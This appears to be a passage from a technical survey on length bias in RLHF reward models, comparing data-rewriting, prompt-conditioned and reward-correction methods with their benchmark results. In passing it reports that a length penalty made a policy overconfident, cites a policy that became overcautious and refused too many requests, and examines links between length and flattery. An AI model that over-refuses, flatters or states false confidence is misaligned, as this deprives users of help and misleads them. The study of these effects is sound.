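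A higher cap doesn't reduce length bias and can increase it. In the earlier example of annotators who skim long pairs, restoring those pairs would raise the longer answer's lead from 0.20 back to 0.51.

Balanced sampling can mean taking equal numbers of pairs from each range of lengths, or equal numbers of wins for longer and shorter answers. Both methods select only from existing pairs, so a range with no pairs stays empty. Balancing wins also lowered accuracy on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets.

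### Rewriting one answer at several lengths

Developers can also build new pairs from old ones. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) treats an answer as the product of two causes, its content and its length, and uses a language model to change one while holding the other fixed. Ordinary data contains few such comparisons because longer answers usually also have more content.

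They started with 699,000 labeled pairs, selected those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then wrote variants that yielded about 945,000 new comparisons. Half the variants kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other half kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

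Suppose a reward model scores a 600-token answer A above a 200-token answer B, and GPT-4o-mini then condenses A to about 200 tokens. If the reward model now scores B higher, A probably ranked first because of its length. Kim and colleagues called a pair biased if more than half of its variants reversed the ranking, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this definition. For these pairs, they added training examples that rank B above the condensed A, and others that rank A above an equally long version of itself with worse content. This produced 412,286 training pairs.

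The new labels can be wrong if condensing a response removed something that the annotator valued. In the example, the original label favored A. The new label favors B, based on a 3-billion-parameter reward model's judgment of the two texts at equal length.

The table gives the percent accuracy of three reward models. ODIN is an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality, then uses only the quality output.

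| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Pairs in which a much shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 21.9 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, trained further on the constructed pairs | 50.6 | 27.6 | 49.3 |

Guessing would score about 50% on RewardBench and 25% on the groups of four in RewardBench 2, so none of these models did much better than guessing on either test. The last column, which includes only pairs that the shorter answer won, shows that the strong preference for long answers disappeared. But a reward model that ignored length and guessed would also score 50% on those pairs.

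The policies differed more. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares chatbot answers, the policy trained on the ordinary reward beat Llama-2-7B-chat 19.0% of the time after an adjustment for length. When the reward was trained with the constructed pairs, the policy won 37.2% of the time, and its answers were little more than half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because the ODIN policy wrote answers of similar length and won only 12.2% of the time. The model had won 17.0% of the time before reinforcement learning, so Lamparth and colleagues suspect that this version of ODIN may have failed to train properly.

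As published, the method doesn't add long answers to the data. Kim and colleagues define "very short" to "very long" by dividing the lengths in the dataset into five equal groups, and they match the length of each rewritten answer to that of the answer it is compared with. If the dataset were capped at 1,024 tokens, a "very long" answer would still be under the cap. They also discard the pairs with the most extreme differences in length.

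A team could extend the idea to answers longer than the cap by having a language model pad an 800-token answer to 3,000 tokens without adding facts, then labeling the padded version as worse. It could also insert an error into one copy of a 3,000-token answer and label that copy as worse. The way the team makes each pair determines the label, so annotators don't have to read the texts, although someone should check a sample. These pairs can teach a reward model to penalize padding and errors in long answers, but they can't show how much detail people want, because the labels don't come from people's preferences.

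### Judging one answer under two prompts

Another kind of constructed pair keeps the answer and changes the prompt. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing how little some reward models use the prompt. A reward model built on Qwen2-1.5B chose the preferred answer in 63.9% of test pairs. Its accuracy was 64.1% when the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and 64.4% when they used prompts from other pairs. The preferred answer was the longer one in 59.8% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have been nearly as accurate.

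Their remedy teaches the model to treat length as something a user can ask for. If the chosen answer has 200 words, they add "150 words or less" to the prompt, which the answer violates. The answer should then score higher under the original prompt. If the rejected answer has 100 words, the same instruction is one that it satisfies, so it should score higher with the instruction than without it. The loss for these comparisons is

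−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the original prompt, x₁ adds an instruction that the chosen answer violates, x₂ adds one that the rejected answer satisfies, and λ balances the two terms. Within each comparison the text of the answer is identical, so a general preference for long answers can't reduce the loss. The researchers train on these comparisons together with the ordinary pairs.

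Both terms are necessary, since removing either one brought accuracy back to about the level of an ordinary reward model. With only the chosen answers, every length instruction appears on the losing side of a comparison, so the model learns to lower the score whenever one is present, and with only the rejected answers it learns to raise the score instead.

Cai and colleagues presented the method at ICLR in 2026, but the results below are from their 2025 preprint. To test accuracy without the help of length, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the preferred answer longer in one version and shorter in the other.

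| Underlying model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The method also improved policies. The researchers trained a small Qwen policy on rewards from the 7-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of the untrained policy. The trained policy won 49% of these comparisons. A policy trained on the ordinary reward won 40%, and its answers were more than twice as long. A version of the method for DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43% to 64%, while a DPO variant with a length penalty left it at 43%. The extra comparisons roughly double the training data, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

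With this method, a length-capped dataset can still supply training examples about long answers, because a 300-word answer violates the instruction "2,000 words or more". But the model never trains on an answer that satisfies that instruction, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether what it learns about length carries over to such answers.

### Four ways to change the reward

The other kind of remedy changes the reward instead of the preference pairs. In the table, r is the ordinary reward and n is the number of tokens in the answer.

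| Method | Formula | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | r(x, y) − λ · n | A value for λ |
| Separate scores (ALBM) | q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y) | Labeled pairs |
| Fitted curve (FiMi-RM) | Train r to lower the Bradley–Terry loss + \|correlation of r with f(n)\| | Labeled pairs |
| Smoothed trend | r(x, y) − m(n) | Scored answers, without labels |

A linear penalty subtracts the same amount, λ, from the reward for every token. If the learned reward rises with length at a constant rate, the right λ cancels that rise, including any part of it that reflects useful detail.

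Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that how much length counts toward the reward should depend on the request. A user who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants more text than one who asks where garlic gets its spice. Their method, ALBM, has the reward model produce a quality score q, a length score ℓ, and a weight w computed from the prompt alone. Extra loss terms push q's correlation with the number of tokens toward 0 and ℓ's toward 1. The weight then determines how much of the length score to add back.

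ALBM was tested on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B as the underlying model. The last column of the table gives the average answer length, in tokens, of policies trained on each reward. The average before this training was 198 tokens.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors on other pairs | Policy's answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
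| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN removed the correlation between reward and length but more than doubled the errors on pairs where people wanted the longer answer. ALBM made fewer of these errors and had the highest overall accuracy, though it beat the ordinary model by only 1 point. GPT-4o chose the ALBM policy over the ordinary policy in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 28%. The balanced policy won 25% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%.

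ALBM learns from the data which prompts call for length. A cap that removes most of the detailed tasks also removes most of the evidence for w, and the model might then give too little weight to length when a user asks for a full contract review.

Zhao and colleagues use the small network f described earlier, which predicts the reward from length alone. Every eight steps, training switches between teaching f to match the reward model's scores and teaching the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with f's predictions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. The researchers used each reward model to label pairs for DPO, and GPT-4 compared the trained policies with their starting model.

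| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Length-adjusted win rate after DPO | Policy's answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the gain on one group offset the loss on the other. The researchers concede that people may really prefer detail, in which case a correlation of exactly zero would be the wrong target.

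*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects a reward model's scores after training. It fits a smooth curve to scores against lengths, using a small regression around each length, and subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the original paper reports an average gain of 2.9 points on RewardBench over 33 reward models, and length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher after DPO. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length.

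### Length curves above the cap

Suppose a team fits a length correction to answers of up to 1,000 tokens, where length adds 1.5 points of reward per thousand tokens. Subtracting that amount completely removes the effect of length in this range, but the team has to guess how the curve continues for longer answers. It could extend the straight line or hold the correction at its last value of 1.5. The table shows the corrected reward's implied probability that a 4,000-token answer is preferred to an equally good 1,000-token one, which should be 50%.

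| What length actually adds to the score at 4,000 tokens | Straight line extended | Last value held |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (keeps rising) | 50% | 99% |
| 1.5 (levels off after 1,000) | 1% | 50% |
| 0 (falls back) | 0.2% | 18% |

In the second row, for instance, the extended line subtracts 6 points from a score that length had raised by only 1.5, which leaves the long answer 4.5 points behind. This could realistically happen, because the curve that Zhao and colleagues found flattens after about 100 tokens. Their method avoids subtracting too much, because it uses the curve only during training and subtracts nothing from later scores. But this also means it doesn't directly influence the scores of answers longer than those in training.

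A team can avoid this guess without collecting preference labels on long answers. Fitting the smoothed trend requires only answers and their scores, so the team can generate long answers with its policy, score them, and include them in the fit. This would remove the 2 points that the reward model in the earlier example adds to every long answer, but it would also remove any real advantage if long answers were better on average.

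A penalty or curve that depends only on length subtracts the same amount from two 4,000-token answers, so it cannot change their ranking. If the reward model has not learned to distinguish good long answers from bad ones, this correction will not fix that. The published experiments provide little evidence about answers of this length, since the policies in Bu et al. and Zhao et al. produced fewer than 300 tokens on average.

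### A trend across prompts and a trend within them

Removing the overall correlation between reward and length can still leave, or even create, a reward that favors longer or shorter answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a quick question have 100 and 200 tokens and both score 0, while two answers to a detailed task have 900 and 1,000 tokens and both score 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.25 per hundred tokens. Subtracting that trend brings the overall correlation to zero, but the 200-token answer now scores about 0.25 below the 100-token one. A policy trained on the corrected reward would learn to write shorter answers, even though the original reward did not favor them within either prompt.

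Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they tested the smoothed-trend correction on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the mean absolute overall correlation across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations among answers to the same prompt, and how often the corrected model's pick beat the uncorrected model's after adjusting for length.

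| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate of the corrected pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The four newer models all ended with a preference for shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five models preferring longer answers. The AllenAI model's picks there were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The win rates in the table are all close to 50%, so the correction did little good or harm on AlpacaEval. The correction had the same fixed strength for every model, and a tuned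 one might do better.

A method by Fein and colleagues did better in the same test. It compares the reward model's internal states for long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in which they differ, and removes that direction before computing the score. This brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. The answers picked after this correction won more than half the time for four of the models, and 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model. Like the smoothed trend, this method needs no preference labels, so a team could fit it to long answers.

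### When a length penalty changes something else

Length penalties carry a different risk. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting four times. To measure confidence, they asked the policy trivia questions and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

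| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

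The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct, which a team checking only length and accuracy would have missed. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty.

The researchers blame the reward model's preference for confident language. Caveats also take up tokens, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. The researchers did not check whether the reward for confidence played a larger role after the penalty was added. This account also does not fully explain the fall in accuracy, which is much larger than the rise in confidence. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the repeated runs probably differed a great deal. The study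 used one dataset, one policy and one reward model, and a single language model graded the trivia answers. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, so the size of the effect in longer answers is unknown.

Other side effects are possible. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a policy trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too many requests.

They also looked for a link between length and flattery in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, where other users had judged that they had. Answers that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and prompts (95% interval 109 to 140). A length penalty might therefore favor flattery, because disagreeing politely takes more words. But they found no reliable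 difference in length when they measured flattery by each model's separate yes-or-no verdict. In the training experiment, the penalty also had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in to a user's objection.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test set can rule out such side effects. Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. People care only about quality. The correction removes only length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated to one another.

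A team then trains four different starting policies on the corrected reward. The features have the same averages and spreads in all four policies' answers, but they are correlated in different ways. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of another feature by

−(its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers) / β.

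This follows from the formula for the best policy. The old reward pushed length up, and every feature correlated with length moved with it. The correction removes that push. The results below use β = 0.5.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
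| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in every row, so any score computed from them is identical too, even if the team knows the true quality of every test answer. Adding test questions or features doesn't help.

In the proof, a side effect is any change in an unrelated feature, whether an increase or a decrease. If the starting policy's long answers were full of caveats, length and confidence would be negatively correlated, and the correction would raise confidence, as in the training experiment.

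One exception is that a team can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting test answers sampled from the starting policy. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely produces, such as very long ones.

The researchers also proved that a team can tell the four outcomes apart by training policies with and without the correction, then measuring true quality and every relevant feature in both policies' answers. This result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, nobody can measure every relevant feature, so a team can only show that the features it measured did not change.

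### Recommended tests and a survey of 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should:

1. Use the reward to choose or train answers, both with and without the correction, and compare the resulting answers for quality.
2. Measure at least length, confidence and flattery in those answers, including features that the correction does not target.
3. Report the spread of the scores before and after, because a change in scale affects the policy without affecting accuracy.
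4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
5. Fit the correction on data from different judges, such as people and language models, and see whether the outcome changes.
6. If quality falls, try weaker versions. If some weaker version improves quality, the correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something that people value.

For a dataset with a length cap, a team should add long answers to the first test and report results for them separately.

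The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, most of them concerned with length. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those findings come from the researchers' own tests. Another twelve reported better answers but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. This group includes the methods of Kim and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Bu and colleagues. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the quality of a policy's answers or did not separate the effect of the correction from other changes. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were.
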